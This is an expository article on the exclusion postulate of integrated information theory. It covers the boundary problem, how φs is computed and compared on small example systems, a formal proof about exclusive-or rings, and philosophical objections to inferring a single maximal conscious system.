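# The exclusion postulate of integrated information theory as an observer-independent rule for boundaries

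## What integrated information theory claims and why it needs a boundary

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. Its proponents identify a conscious experience with a particular kind of causal structure, which a set of physical parts has when those parts act on each other as a whole. They hold that one could in principle calculate this structure for any set of interacting parts, whether neurons or logic gates. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, when several sets share parts, only the set that is causally hardest to break up is conscious, and its boundary is the boundary of the conscious thing.

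Any theory that ties consciousness to a measurable physical property needs a rule of this sort. A brain contains many smaller systems, such as each hemisphere, the cortex, and the cortex minus one neuron. It also belongs to larger ones, such as the body or a pair of people in conversation. Even ten neurons form 1,023 groups, counting single neurons and the full ten, and each neuron belongs to 512 of them. If the property comes in degrees, a measure that gives a positive reading for a brain will tend to give one for many of its subsystems, for the brain plus some irrelevant appendage, and for a crowd of people. Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016) call this the boundary problem in *System, Subsystem, Hive*. They argue that either the measure tracks something incidental to consciousness or there are vastly more minds than anyone supposes.

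### When several things make up one thing

Philosophers have a more general version of the problem. Van Inwagen (1987), in *When Are Objects Parts?*, asked what one would have to do to some separate material objects to make them compose a further object. He called this the special composition question. On his definition, bricks compose a house if they are all parts of it, no two of them overlap, and every part of the house shares a part with at least one brick. An answer would give the conditions under which composition happens, but it would not explain what composition is. Similarly, one can know that every number except zero has a reciprocal without knowing what a reciprocal is.

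The obvious answers to when parts form a whole have counterexamples. If contact were enough, two people who shake hands would create a new object with both of them as parts, and it would cease to exist when they let go. Van Inwagen thought this plainly false, though he admitted that he could not derive its falsity from anything more plausible. *When do parts form wholes?* (McQueen and Tsuchiya, 2023) describes how such failures have pushed philosophers towards two extremes. Nihilists hold that nothing ever composes anything, so only partless particles exist. Universalists hold that any things compose something, so a coffee mug and the King of England together make up an object. Anyone who wants a position in between has to deal with counterexamples like the handshake, and also with vagueness. If parts must be "close enough" together, and nothing fixes how close that is, then in borderline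 cases there is no fact about whether a further object exists. McQueen and Tsuchiya propose IIT's maximum of integrated information as the missing condition. Tononi devised it for consciousness, but it has the right form, because it takes some units and determines whether they make up one thing.

Van Inwagen also insisted that the handshake verdict was "in no sense a matter of convention", which is close to what "observer-independent" means here. A boundary is observer-independent if its location does not depend on who describes the system or what they want from the description. Constellations fail this test, since the stars of Orion form a figure only for people who look from roughly our position in space and group them that way. An observer-independent fact can still depend on context, as who is tallest in a room depends on who else is there but not on who does the measuring.

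Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, illustrated the contrast with a digital camera. A sensor chip with a million on/off photodiodes can enter 2^1,000,000 different states, and a photographer can treat each state as a single image. But the photodiodes do not affect one another, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would not change the camera's performance, provided each piece still received its light. The unity of the image comes from the person who looks at it. Tononi wanted to measure the unity that a system has through its own internal interactions.

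### From properties of experience to requirements on matter

Tononi and his colleagues start from experience itself, whereas most neuroscientists who study consciousness start from the brain and ask which of its activities go with experience. The current version of the theory, presented in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), begins with the claim that experience exists, which nobody can coherently doubt because the doubting would itself be an experience. It then identifies the properties that every experience must have by excluding any that a conceivable experience could lack. Selfhood and space are excluded because one can conceive of experiences without a sense of self or any feeling of space. According to the paper, people have reached such states through dreams, meditation or drugs. Five properties remain, and together with existence they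 make up the theory's axioms.

Each axiom has a matching postulate, which is a requirement on the substrate of the experience, the set of physical units that supports it. IIT defines physical existence operationally, as having cause–effect power, the capacity both to undergo effects and to produce them.

| Property | What the axiom ascribes to every experience | What the postulate requires of the substrate |
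|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is an experience | Its units can undergo and produce effects |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | It has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this specific experience | In its present state, it selects one specific cause state and one specific effect state |
| Integration | It is one whole, irreducible to separate experiences | It selects them as one set, irreducible to separate subsets |
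| Exclusion | It is definite, this whole and no other | It selects them as one definite set of units |
| Composition | It has a structure of distinctions and relations | Its subsets have causes and effects within the set, and these can overlap |

A person waking up in a bedroom can illustrate integration and exclusion, the two rows that matter most for boundaries. The left and right sides of the room appear together in a single view, which is integration. The view also shows exclusion because it covers the whole visual field, not just the left half, but leaves out the wall behind the person's head.

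Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to postulates an "inference to a good explanation", and nobody claims that it is a logical deduction. One can reject it as early as the first row. An epiphenomenalist, who thinks that brain events cause experiences but that experiences cause nothing, accepts that experience exists but denies that existing requires producing effects. This objection appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*. The axioms may also not be equally secure. In *Integrated information theory*, a broadly sympathetic review by outside researchers, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) accept exclusion as a reasonable assumption but note that, unlike the other axioms, it "is not obvious from introspection".

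The theory's central claim is that if a set of units meets all the requirements, its experience is identical to the cause–effect structure the set specifies, leaving nothing about the experience unexplained.

### Units, candidates and complexes

To apply the postulates, an investigator first describes the system as a set of units. A unit, such as a neuron or a logic gate, has a state (firing or silent, on or off) and a rule for updating that state at each time step. Three on/off units have eight possible joint states, so the complete description of such a system is an eight-by-eight table. For each joint state, the table gives the probability of each possible next state if someone set the units to that joint state. Albantakis and colleagues treat this table as containing everything relevant about the system's causal powers, with no further role for properties like mass or charge.

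Any set of these units is a candidate system. Two candidates overlap when they share a unit. When assessing one candidate, the investigator treats the units outside it as background conditions, which contribute nothing of their own to what the candidate is.

Each candidate has a value of system integrated information, written φs. This is the amount of the system's causal power over its own past and future that is lost when the system is cut at its weakest point. If a set has two halves that never interact, as with the camera chip, a cut between them destroys nothing and φs is zero. A candidate with a higher φs than every other candidate that overlaps it is a complex, which the theory identifies as a conscious whole. In a small example from Albantakis and colleagues with units A, B and C, the pair AB is the complex because it has a φs of 0.17, while the full trio has 0.13 and A alone has 0.04.

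Capital Φ, or "big phi", is a different quantity from φs. Once the comparison has identified a complex, the investigator examines the causes and effects that its subsets have within it, and how these overlap. Each of these components has an integrated information value, and Φ is the sum of these values. The theory equates Φ with the quantity of consciousness. In the current version, φs determines which set of units is conscious, and Φ plays no part in drawing that boundary. Before 2023, however, papers often used Φ for the quantity that decides between candidates.

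### How exclusion entered the theory

The idea that a conscious system must be both unified and highly differentiated is older than IIT. Barrett and colleagues trace it to the "dynamic core" hypothesis that Tononi and Gerald Edelman published in 1998. That hypothesis linked these two features of experience to neural dynamics but gave no sufficient condition for consciousness.

That came in 2004, along with the notion of a complex. Tononi ranked all subsets of two or more elements by their Φ and discarded every subset that lay inside a larger one with a higher value. He called the remaining subsets complexes and described them as the "subjects" of experience. Each complex had a boundary, since elements outside it contributed nothing to its experience even if they exchanged signals with it. But the boundaries were not exclusive, because one element could belong to several complexes and, as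 he wrote, "complexes can overlap". In the example above, AB passes his test because the only larger set has a lower value, and ABC passes because no larger set contains it. The result is two subjects, one inside the other, which is the system/subsystem version of the boundary problem.

Four years later David Balduzzi and Tononi, in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, tied the measure to a system's state at a given moment. They kept much the same definition of a complex, and reserved the term "main complex" for one whose own subsets all have strictly lower values. Tononi (2012), in *Integrated information theory of consciousness*, named exclusion as the axiom that every experience is limited to particular things and not others. In IIT 3.0, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, stated the physical rule most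 bluntly: "Of all overlapping sets of elements, only one set can be conscious". Under this rule AB now excludes ABC, and a complex must also be a maximum over the size of its elements and the length of its time steps.

IIT 4.0 still rules out overlapping conscious systems, but it changed the quantity used to choose between overlapping candidates. It uses φs, which William Marshall and colleagues had set out earlier in 2023 in *System Integrated Information*.

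### The postulate and its three features

In the wording of Albantakis and colleagues, exclusion requires a substrate to have definite cause–effect power, which means that it must select its cause state and effect state "as this whole set of units". Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, add "all of them, neither less nor more". Taken alone, this demands only that there be some definite set. To find out which one, the theory's proponents bring in a further premise, the principle of maximal existence, according to which "what exists is what exists the most". They measure how much a candidate exists as one thing by its φs. The working rule is then that a set of units S is a complex if

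φs(S) > φs(T)

for every competing candidate T that shares at least one unit with S. The same maximum also settles the grain of the description, which covers the size of the units, the length of the time step and the coarseness of the states.

The exclusion postulate works as a rule for boundaries because it selects only one system among overlapping candidates, leaves no overlap between the systems it selects, and does not depend on an observer.

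A threshold on φs would not select a single set, because many overlapping sets could exceed it. Under exclusion, a set can have a high φs and still not be a complex. McQueen and Tsuchiya distinguish the ways this can happen, and the three-unit example contains all of them. ABC has a lower φs than one of its own subsets, the single unit A has a lower φs than a larger set that contains it, and BC has a lower φs than AB, with which it shares only B.

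The ban on overlap extends this result across a whole system. Tononi and Boly describe a repeated search. The set of units with the highest φs anywhere in the substrate is the first complex. Its units are then set aside, and the search repeats among the remaining units until none are left. The substrate "condenses", in their word, into complexes that share no units. A neuron that belongs to one person's complex therefore cannot also belong to a second subject within the same brain, or to a subject made up of several people. This is how IIT answers the boundary problem that Fekete and colleagues pose. The subsystems and the crowd may well have integrated information, but they are not conscious so long as they share units with a set that has more.

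Albantakis and colleagues require that the quality and quantity of a conscious entity's existence be "observer-independent" and not arbitrary. Their calculation therefore uses the system's actual state, rather than an average over many states, and gives every possible state equal weight, regardless of how often each was recorded. Investigators also don't choose whether to describe a brain in neurons or in molecules, since the correct grain is the one that maximizes integrated information. The theory still defines physical existence by what a conscious observer could establish by manipulating things, but that observer only measures. Two investigators with complete knowledge of the same units should identify the same complexes, whatever their purposes.

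Many familiar boundaries do not have this standing in IIT. Tononi and Boly expect the human body to have more integrated information than most overlapping sets, which makes it a useful unit for biologists, and they say much the same of the heart and the liver. They call such things extrinsic entities, which exist only for something else. On their account, the boundary of a conscious person lies somewhere within the brain, not at the skin, and surrounds a large set of units that they expect to find mainly in the posterior and central cortex.

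## How the rule selects one set of units

To find the complexes in a system, an investigator calculates φs for every candidate, which is most of the work, and then compares the results. Albantakis and colleagues set out the procedure in IIT 4.0. Most published values of φs follow their version, although Tononi and two colleagues changed one part of it in 2026.

In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) illustrate the rule with four on/off units in a square, with A above B and C above D, all currently off. Each unit has a 5% chance of being on at the next step. That chance rises by 5 percentage points if the unit is on now, and by 60 points if its horizontal neighbour is on. In the first version of the example, vertical neighbours do not influence each other.

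### From transition probabilities to causes and effects

The starting point is the table of transition probabilities, p(u′ | u), where u is a state of all the units and u′ is a possible state one step later. Setting the units to u matters because merely watching a system can confuse causes with coincidences. The theory also assumes that units cannot affect one another within a single step, so the probability for the whole system is the product of the probabilities for its n units:

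p(u′ | u) = p(u′₁ | u) × p(u′₂ | u) × … × p(u′ₙ | u)

In the square, the chance that all four units stay off is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81.

Suppose the candidate is A alone, which makes B, C and D background. To assess A's effects, the investigator holds the background in its current state. With C off, A will be off at the next step with probability 0.95 if it is off now, and 0.90 if someone turns it on. A's causes are harder to assess because they depend on the background's state one step earlier. The investigator estimates the probabilities of its earlier states with Bayes' rule, assuming beforehand that all previous states of the four units were equally likely, and finds about a 25% chance that C was on. Averaged over C's two possible previous states, the probability that A would be off now is 0.80 if it was off before, and 0.75 if it was on.

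The next quantity is intrinsic information, written ii, which measures how strongly the candidate's current state s is tied to one particular next state or previous state, s̄:

ii_e(s, s̄) = p_e(s̄ | s) × log₂ [ p_e(s̄ | s) / p_e(s̄) ]

ii_c(s, s̄) = p_c←(s̄ | s) × log₂ [ p_c(s | s̄) / p_c(s) ]

The subscripts e and c stand for effect and cause. In the first line, p_e(s̄ | s) is the probability that the current state s leads to s̄, and p_e(s̄) is the average of that probability over all the states the candidate could be in now, weighted equally. The logarithm measures how much the current state raises the probability of s̄ above this average. In the second line, it measures how much the earlier state s̄ raises the probability of the current one. The factor in front of the logarithm, which Albantakis and colleagues call selectivity, is the probability of the next or previous state s̄. The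 arrow in p_c← marks the probability of a previous state given the current one.

For A, the effect side is 0.95 × log₂(0.95 / 0.925), or about 0.037, and the cause side is 0.52 × log₂(0.80 / 0.775), or about 0.024. Both values are in "ibits", the theory's unit, which is a bit weighted by a probability.

Selectivity keeps large candidates from being selected just because they are large. A candidate with more units can depart further from chance, since any one joint state of many units is improbable by chance. But its influence can also spread over more states, which lowers selectivity. For example, a fully determined unit paired with a purely random one has less intrinsic information than the determined unit alone.

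The investigator calculates ii for every possible s̄ and keeps the effect state and the cause state with the highest values, written s′_e and s′_c. For A, both are "off". In the theory's terms, the system "specifies" these states over itself. They may differ from the system's actual next and previous states, which also depend on outside influences.

### Cutting the system at its weakest point

A single unit cannot be divided into parts, so its φs is the smaller of its two values. For A, that is 0.024, the figure Marshall and colleagues report.

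For a larger candidate, the investigator tries every permitted cut. A cut, θ, divides the units into two or more parts and severs each part's inputs, its outputs or both. Severing an input means replacing it with noise, so the receiving unit behaves as if that input were equally likely to be in any of its states. One-way cuts are necessary because a unit that receives signals from the others but sends none back would otherwise seem to belong to the whole. Severing that unit's outputs to the others changes nothing, which shows that it does not belong.

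The loss from a cut has the same form as intrinsic information, except that the comparison is now with the cut system:

φ_e(s, θ) = p_e(s′_e | s) × log₂ [ p_e(s′_e | s) / p_e^θ(s′_e | s) ]

φ_c(s, θ) = p_c←(s′_c | s) × log₂ [ p_c(s | s′_c) / p_c^θ(s | s′_c) ]

Here p^θ is the probability after the cut, and negative results count as zero. The overall loss for the cut, φs(s, θ), is the smaller of φ_e and φ_c. The theory's proponents justify taking the smaller value, and judging a system by its weakest cut, with a principle of minimal existence, that "nothing exists more than the least it exists".

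The weakest cut is not simply the one with the smallest loss. Splitting off one unit severs few connections, so it would often look cheapest even in a system with no real division at that point. The investigator therefore divides each loss by the number of connections the cut could sever, and looks for the lowest ratio:

θ′ = the cut that minimizes φs(s, θ) / Σᵢ |S⁽ⁱ⁾| |X⁽ⁱ⁾|

S⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th part, X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of units whose influence on that part the cut removes, and the vertical bars mean "number of units in". The sum counts every possible one-way connection across the cut, whether or not the system has it. *System Integrated Information* proves that this sum also equals the largest loss that the cut could cause in any system of that size. With this correction, the procedure can find a narrow bridge between two large clusters and does not separate single units by default.

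The ratio only determines which cut to use. The candidate's φs is the loss at that cut before division, φs(s, θ′). If several cuts tie for the lowest ratio, the rule uses the one with the largest loss.

The tie rule affects even the smallest cases. In the square's first version, the vertical pair AB has a φs of 0, because cutting A from B changes nothing. Marshall and colleagues then add a faint vertical influence, which raises a unit's chance of being on by 1 percentage point when its vertical neighbour is on. Cutting either unit's influence on the other now produces a loss of about 0.0024. Cutting both influences produces a loss of 0.0049 but severs two connections, so all three cuts have the same loss per connection. The tie rule selects the cut that severs both, which gives the published φs of 0.005.

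A alone therefore has a higher value (0.024) than the whole, AB (0.005). If the vertical influence rises from 1 point to 25, the order reverses. By the same formulas, the pair's value rises to about 0.17, while A's hardly changes.

### The search for complexes

Once every candidate has a score, the repeated search for complexes can begin. With U₀ as the full set of units under study, round k of the search is:

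S*ₖ = the candidate S within Uₖ with the highest φs

Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ without the units of S*ₖ

Removing the winner's units eliminates every candidate that overlaps the winner, but those units still count as background in later rounds. If overlapping candidates tie, the first round can end without a winner.

In the square without vertical links, A and its horizontal neighbour C influence each other strongly, and by the formulas above the pair has a φs of about 0.6, as does the pair BD. This exceeds A's 0.024, so A alone is not a complex. Any larger set has a φs of zero because nothing connects the two rows. The search therefore selects both horizontal pairs as complexes, since they tie but share no units.

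*System Integrated Information* gives a less regular example with eight units. Units A to E form a loop in which each strongly influences the next. F mostly influences itself. G and H are closely linked to each other but very noisy. Weak connections join the three groups. The search selects F first, with a φs of 0.49, then the five-unit loop with 0.12, and finally GH with 0.06.

The loop shows how a whole can have a higher φs than its parts. Adding B, C and D to A in turn increases intrinsic information at every step, but φs stays low because these sets are open chains, and a one-way cut can separate a unit at the end of an open chain without severing any strong link. Adding E closes the loop, which rules out such a cut, and φs rises sharply. Adding F, G or H then lowers φs again, because the added unit's weak links create a new place to cut. The boundary therefore lies around the loop, since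 adding or removing a unit would create a weak point.

A set can qualify with a low φs. GH has an eighth of F's φs but qualifies because no remaining candidate scores higher. The search can even select a set with a lower φs than an overlapping candidate, if an earlier selection has already eliminated that candidate. Albantakis and colleagues therefore describe having a higher φs than every overlapping set as a sufficient condition for being a complex.

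### Choosing the grain

So far the units have been taken as given, but φs must also determine their grain. Albantakis and colleagues sketched how it does this, and *Intrinsic units* gives the full method.

The rule starts from micro units, the smallest things that anyone can manipulate and observe, each of which has exactly two states. An investigator defines a macro unit by choosing its constituents, the number of time steps over which to observe them, and a mapping from each possible sequence of their states to "on" or "off". A macro unit that spans several steps is also assigned a share of the background units, because these can carry influence from one unit to another during those steps. No two macro units in a system may share constituents or background units, so that the same causal power is never counted twice.

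Macro units also have only two states. Marshall and colleagues argue that with more, causal power from the finer level would carry over into the coarser one, where no cut between macro units could test it. Even with two states, the number of possible mappings grows quickly, from 14 for two constituents observed for one step to 65,534 for the same two observed for two steps.

Without a further restriction, one could create a system merely by grouping unrelated micro units. The method therefore requires a macro unit, when treated as a system, to have a higher φs than anything that can be built from its own constituents at the same grain or finer. Marshall and colleagues call such a unit "maximally irreducible within", and they designed the square to illustrate the requirement. AB is not a valid macro unit without a vertical link, because its φs is zero, or with the faint link, because A alone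 has a higher φs. It is valid only with the strong link. Earlier versions of the framework did not apply this test to the units themselves.

A macro unit does not have to have a higher φs than larger sets that contain it or sets that partly overlap it. A unit that met this requirement would be a complex in its own right and could not be part of another complex. The theory maximizes the φs of the whole system, so the units can have whatever grain makes that φs highest, and the grain can differ from unit to unit.

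The investigator works upwards, first testing combinations of micro units, then combinations that include the macro units found so far, and so on. For each resulting system, the investigator derives a new table of transition probabilities by removing any influence that passes through another macro unit's constituents, calculating the probabilities of whole sequences of micro states, averaging over the background, and then translating the result into macro states. The earlier steps for finding φs then apply unchanged. A complex must have a higher φs than every other admissible system, at any grain, that shares at least one micro unit with it.

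The rule can select coarser units over finer ones, because a coarse description omits detail but can also omit noise and weak points. In one example in *Intrinsic units*, two micro units each behave roughly like an AND gate, tending to be on only if both were on before, with an error probability of about 5%. An investigator can replace the two with a single macro unit that counts as on when both are on and as off otherwise. The macro unit has a higher φs than the pair of micro units.

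### The 2026 revision of φs

This last result no longer holds under a newer definition of φs. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, argue that the 2023 formula captures only half of what it should. That formula gives a single unit that always copies its own state a φs of 1, the highest value possible for a single on/off unit. An experimenter can turn the unit on and off and see that it copies. But if left alone in the "on" state, it will only ever be on, and so, they argue, it has no alternatives among which it could make a difference.

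Mayner and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, which they call intrinsic differentiation. On the effect side it is

i_diff = −log₂ p_e(s′_e | s)

This is zero when the effect state is certain and grows as it becomes less probable. They rename the old intrinsic information "intrinsic specification", and redefine ii as the smallest of the differentiation and specification values across causes and effects. The revised measure is then

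φs = min { φ_c, φ_e, ii }

A perfectly deterministic system and a perfectly random one now both have a φs of zero, for opposite reasons. For a unit that copies itself with probability p, φs reaches its maximum of 0.427 at p = 0.744.

For many noisy systems the new requirement makes no difference. The values of 0.024 and 0.005 in the square stay the same, because differentiation is well above the other quantities. Mayner and colleagues also reanalyse a six-unit network from the 2023 paper, in which a parameter K controls how deterministic the units are. All six units form one complex when K is above about 0.775, and below that the network splits into pairs. Differentiation starts to limit φs only when K exceeds about 2.8, so the switch between one complex and pairs happens under either definition.

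For the two AND-like gates, however, the macro unit scores higher than the micro pair under the revised measure only if p is above 0.096. At the original value of 0.05, the rule now selects the micro pair, although the gates have not changed. A rule that takes the maximum gives a definite answer only once the quantity to be maximized is fixed, and the theory's developers were still adjusting that quantity in 2026.

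### A family of rings in which the whole always wins

All the examples so far are small because exact calculation becomes impractical at around a dozen units. The value for one size cannot be used to predict the value for the next. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, gave the first proof that ever larger systems can satisfy exclusion as wholes, using the 2023 definition of φs.

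The system is a ring of N on/off units. At each step, a unit takes the exclusive-or of its own state and those of its next two clockwise neighbours, so it turns on if an odd number of the three are on. Mayeux proved that if N is at least 8 and not divisible by 3, the whole ring is a complex in every state, because its φs is at least 4 and every smaller set of its units has a φs below 4.

Each unit computes exclusive-or, so if a cut turns one of its inputs into a coin flip, its output becomes a coin flip too, whatever the other inputs are. The probability of the correct output falls from 1 to ½, which is a loss of one bit, and losing a second input doesn't increase the loss. For the whole ring, the loss in bits is therefore the number of units that lose at least one input, which Mayeux calls damaged units.

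This count works for effects in any such ring, but it works for causes only if each state has exactly one possible predecessor, which is why N must not be divisible by 3. In a ring of nine, for instance, the all-off state can follow either itself or a repeating pattern of on, on, off.

To show that the ring has a φs of at least 4, Mayeux ruled out every cut that damages three units or fewer. Such cuts cause small losses, but they also sever few connections, so their ratios are too high. For a ring of eight, the proof's inequalities give these figures:

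| Units damaged | Connections severed | Loss divided by connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | at most 16 | at least 0.125 |
| 3 | at most 26 | at least 0.115 |
| 4, by a cut into three arcs | at least 36 | at most 0.111 |

The cut into three arcs has a lower ratio than any cut in the first three rows, so the weakest cut must damage at least four units.

Smaller sets are easier to divide. If the eight units are numbered clockwise, a cut that removes all outside inputs to units 5, 6 and 7 damages units 6 and 7, because unit 6 takes input from 7 and 8, and unit 7 takes input from 8 and 1. If unit 8 is left out of the candidate set, it becomes background, and its influence on units 6 and 7 no longer counts as a connection that a cut could sever. Unit 6 then has no outside input left to cut, so the same cut damages only unit 7, which halves the damage from separating the block.

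The cut severs 12 possible connections, from the four other units to the three in the block, for a loss of at most 1, so the lowest ratio for the seven units cannot exceed 1/12. No cut through seven units can sever more than 7 × 6 = 42 connections, so their φs is at most 42/12, or 3.5. For a set of m units, where m is at least 2, the general bound is 4m/(m + 1), which is always below 4. The bound holds even if the units are not next to each other, since any smaller set has at least one gap where such a cut can be placed.

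Mayeux also proved that the structure integrated information, Φ, of these rings grows very fast with their size, although each unit still takes input from only two others. When all the units are on, a ring of 20 has a Φ of more than 26 million.

Both theorems have been checked in Lean, a program that verifies every inference in a formal proof. The code includes about 7,300 lines for the definitions of IIT 4.0, about 7,200 for the proof of exclusion and about 2,000 for the result about Φ. Mayeux chose the problem, the system and the statements to prove. AI language models wrote the formal proofs and found counterexamples to some intermediate claims. Exact calculations on small rings had suggested what to prove.

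Lean guarantees that the theorems follow from the definitions as Mayeux encoded them, but people still have to judge whether the code matches the published theory. The two seem to differ on single units, which have a φs of zero in Mayeux's code but positive values in Albantakis and colleagues' theory. The difference doesn't affect the result here, because a single on/off unit can have a φs of at most 1 and so could never be selected over the ring.

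The theorem's scope is a more serious limitation. The theorem assumes there are no units outside the ring, so the ring only needs more integrated information than its own parts. A ring inside a brain or a machine would also need more than any set that combines some or all of its units with others outside, and the proof does not cover these sets. It also does not compare the ring with descriptions at a coarser grain, which the full exclusion postulate requires.

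The proof also depends on the theory's use of a ratio to select the weakest cut. If φs were simply the smallest loss from any cut, the whole ring would score no more than 1, and the bound of 4 that separates it from its parts would no longer hold. The argument shows that every cut with the lowest ratio damages at least four units, so any choice among them would give a φs of at least 4. The proof therefore does not need the convention that the largest loss counts when several cuts tie for the lowest ratio, although Mayeux describes it as "load-bearing".

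The ring is deterministic, so under the revised definition from Mayner and colleagues, every set of its units, including the whole ring, has zero intrinsic differentiation. Each set would then have a φs of zero, and the ring would contain no complex at the grain Mayeux uses. A coarser grain might still yield one, because several micro states can underlie the same macro state, and Mayner and colleagues count that as a source of differentiation.

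## The argument from one definite experience to one maximal system

Whatever formula for φs the theory's developers settle on, they need a reason to think that the set with the highest value is conscious and that the sets overlapping it are not. Their reason is an argument that begins with a single experience. In IIT 4.0 it runs roughly as follows:

1. Every experience is definite. It has the content it has, no less and no more.
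2. The physical substrate of an experience must account for this property.
3. So the substrate must be a definite set of units.
4. Among sets of units that compete for existence, the one that exists is the one that exists the most.
5. The extent to which a set of units exists as one thing is its φs.
6. So the substrate is the set with a higher φs than every set that overlaps it.

Only the claim that experience is definite is evident, according to the theory's proponents. Albantakis and colleagues call it immediate and irrefutable, meaning that people know it without inference and can't coherently deny it. The demand that the substrate account for this definiteness rests on assumptions about method, such as the assumptions that a world exists independently of experience and that people can learn about it by manipulating its smallest parts. The claim that what exists is what exists the most,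 and the use of φs to measure existence, are principles of explanation. Albantakis and colleagues think a good explanation covers many facts precisely and in a unified way, is coherent and simpler than its rivals, and makes testable predictions. A critic can therefore accept the axiom and reject the conclusion without contradiction, provided another principle explains as much.

Tononi and his co-authors have expressed varying confidence in the axioms. In 2014 Oizumi and colleagues presented them as truths that "cannot be doubted and do not need proof", and the postulates as assumptions about the physical world. In *Consciousness* (2015), Tononi and Koch called the axioms themselves "assumptions about our own experience" and left open whether all five were valid.

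### What the axiom asserts

The wording of the exclusion axiom has also changed. Oizumi and colleagues wrote that "at any given time there is only one experience having its full content", and that each experience has definite borders. Albantakis and colleagues shortened this to "Experience is definite: it is *this* whole". Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) add in *Shannon information and integrated information* that an experience contains all it contains and cannot be "indefinite".

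The 2014 version includes a claim about how many experiences there are, while the later ones describe only what a given experience is like. Cerullo (2015) objected in *The Problem with Phi* that the 2014 version claims more than phenomenology, the careful description of experience, can support. Barrett and colleagues still read the axiom in the stronger way, as ruling out simultaneous experiences with more or less content than the given one, which they consider reasonable but not obvious from introspection.

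The weaker claim is easier to defend. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Integrated Information Theory Wiki* that one can imagine an experience containing more or less than one's own, but it would still contain exactly what it contained.

Even so, some experiences seem vague. People are often unsure whether they really see something at the edge of their visual field, and someone who glances at a speckled hen does not see any particular number of speckles. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, suggests two replies on IIT's behalf. A person may experience more than they can remember or describe, so uncertainty about an experience need not mean that the experience is vague. And an experience of an indefinite number of speckles can itself be definite. Both replies are plausible, but the first makes the axiom less evident, because introspection could no longer confirm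 it in the doubtful cases.

Bayne (2018), in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*, questioned the whole method, arguing that an axiom must be both self-evidently true of all consciousness and substantive enough to constrain a theory, and that several of IIT's axioms fail one test or the other. He interpreted exclusion as the claim that consciousness is not vague, and pointed out that philosophers such as David Papineau and Michael Tye reject that claim. He would prefer to treat consciousness as a natural kind and look for properties that regularly occur together, then for the mechanism that explains why.

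In *Symposium on Bayne*, an online discussion of the paper, Mørch replied that disagreement alone does not refute an axiom. An axiom only has to be evident on introspection, and many who reject IIT's axioms do so for other reasons, such as a general distrust of introspection. She also thought that a theory of consciousness needs some such principle to cover unresponsive patients, animals very different from us and artificial intelligence, where common sense offers no independent check. Bayne answered that introspection might reveal what human experience must be like, but he could not see how it would do so for every possible experience. Human experience might be unusual, and even if it is always unified, an octopus's might not be. This reply is especially strong against exclusion, because IIT applies the rule to logic gates and galaxies as well as brains.

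Colin Klein, who mostly agreed with Bayne, suggested treating IIT's axioms as mathematicians now treat Euclid's. Euclid's postulate about parallel lines seemed obvious for centuries, until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it and physicists found that one of these describes spacetime better. On this approach, axioms define a class of models, and whether the world fits one of them is a separate question. IIT with and without exclusion would then be two models, and the choice between them would depend on which fits the world better.

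### From one definite experience to only one experience

Even if every experience is perfectly definite, it doesn't follow that experiences never overlap. David Chalmers noted this in 2015, and Mørch considers it the most pressing problem for the argument. A thing with a definite border can contain a part with its own definite border, as the United States contains California. The axiom excludes an experience whose border is blurred or undecided between several places, but it allows two overlapping sets of units to each support a definite experience.

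IIT's proponents defend another axiom, that experience must be unified, in a way that makes the gap easier to see. Albantakis and colleagues argue that anyone who tries to conceive of an experience that is not unified ends up conceiving of two unified experiences. Similarly, anyone who tries to conceive of an experience with two borders may end up conceiving of two experiences with one border each, both of which would satisfy the exclusion axiom.

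Tononi and colleagues (2016) describe someone at a piano who sees a blue book. This person is not having an experience with less content, such as the same scene in black and white, or with more, such as one that adds a feeling of their blood pressure. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, objects that this description presupposes a single experiencer. The person at the piano isn't having the black-and-white experience, but some part of their brain might be. Concluding that no such experience exists because the person doesn't notice it is an argument from ignorance. Introspection couldn't settle the question, because if a brain contained many overlapping subjects, each could sincerely report being the only one.

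Blackmon also thinks that the Wada test provides medical evidence of overlap. In this test, doctors anaesthetize one hemisphere of a patient's brain at a time before surgery to find out where language and memory are located. One patient noticed no difference when the right hemisphere was anaesthetized, but recalled that when the left was anaesthetized, "I had no words." Blackmon argues that the working hemisphere must have noticed the loss. To notice it, he thinks, that hemisphere must already have been conscious when it was also part of a larger conscious region.

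IIT's proponents can reply that the complex shrinks to the working hemisphere and expands again when the drug wears off. Blackmon answers that the hemisphere would then either have false memories of being conscious or remember what it was like to be a different, larger thing. The second possibility seems less strange than he suggests. A hemisphere can retain traces of what happened while it was part of a larger whole, and the patient would give the same report whether or not the hemisphere previously had its own experience. The Wada test therefore doesn't establish overlap, but the report of a single experience doesn't rule it out.

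### Moon on causes within a system

IIT also applies exclusion inside a conscious system, and Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, found a similar gap there. In IIT 3.0, the version Moon discusses, a mechanism is a group of units within the system. It may have several candidate causes, each a set of possible past states of some group of units. Exclusion allows it only one cause, the one with the most integrated information, and only one effect, selected the same way. These causes and effects make up the experience, and Moon compares them to qualia, the individual qualities of experience such as redness.

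Moon finds it plausible that a mechanism must produce information to contribute to an informative experience, and must integrate information to contribute to a unified one. But an experience could apparently be exclusive even if some of its mechanisms had several causes. Oizumi and colleagues appealed to a causal version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should not posit more causes than necessary. Moon replies that the principle supports having as few causes as possible, and the fewest possible might still be two.

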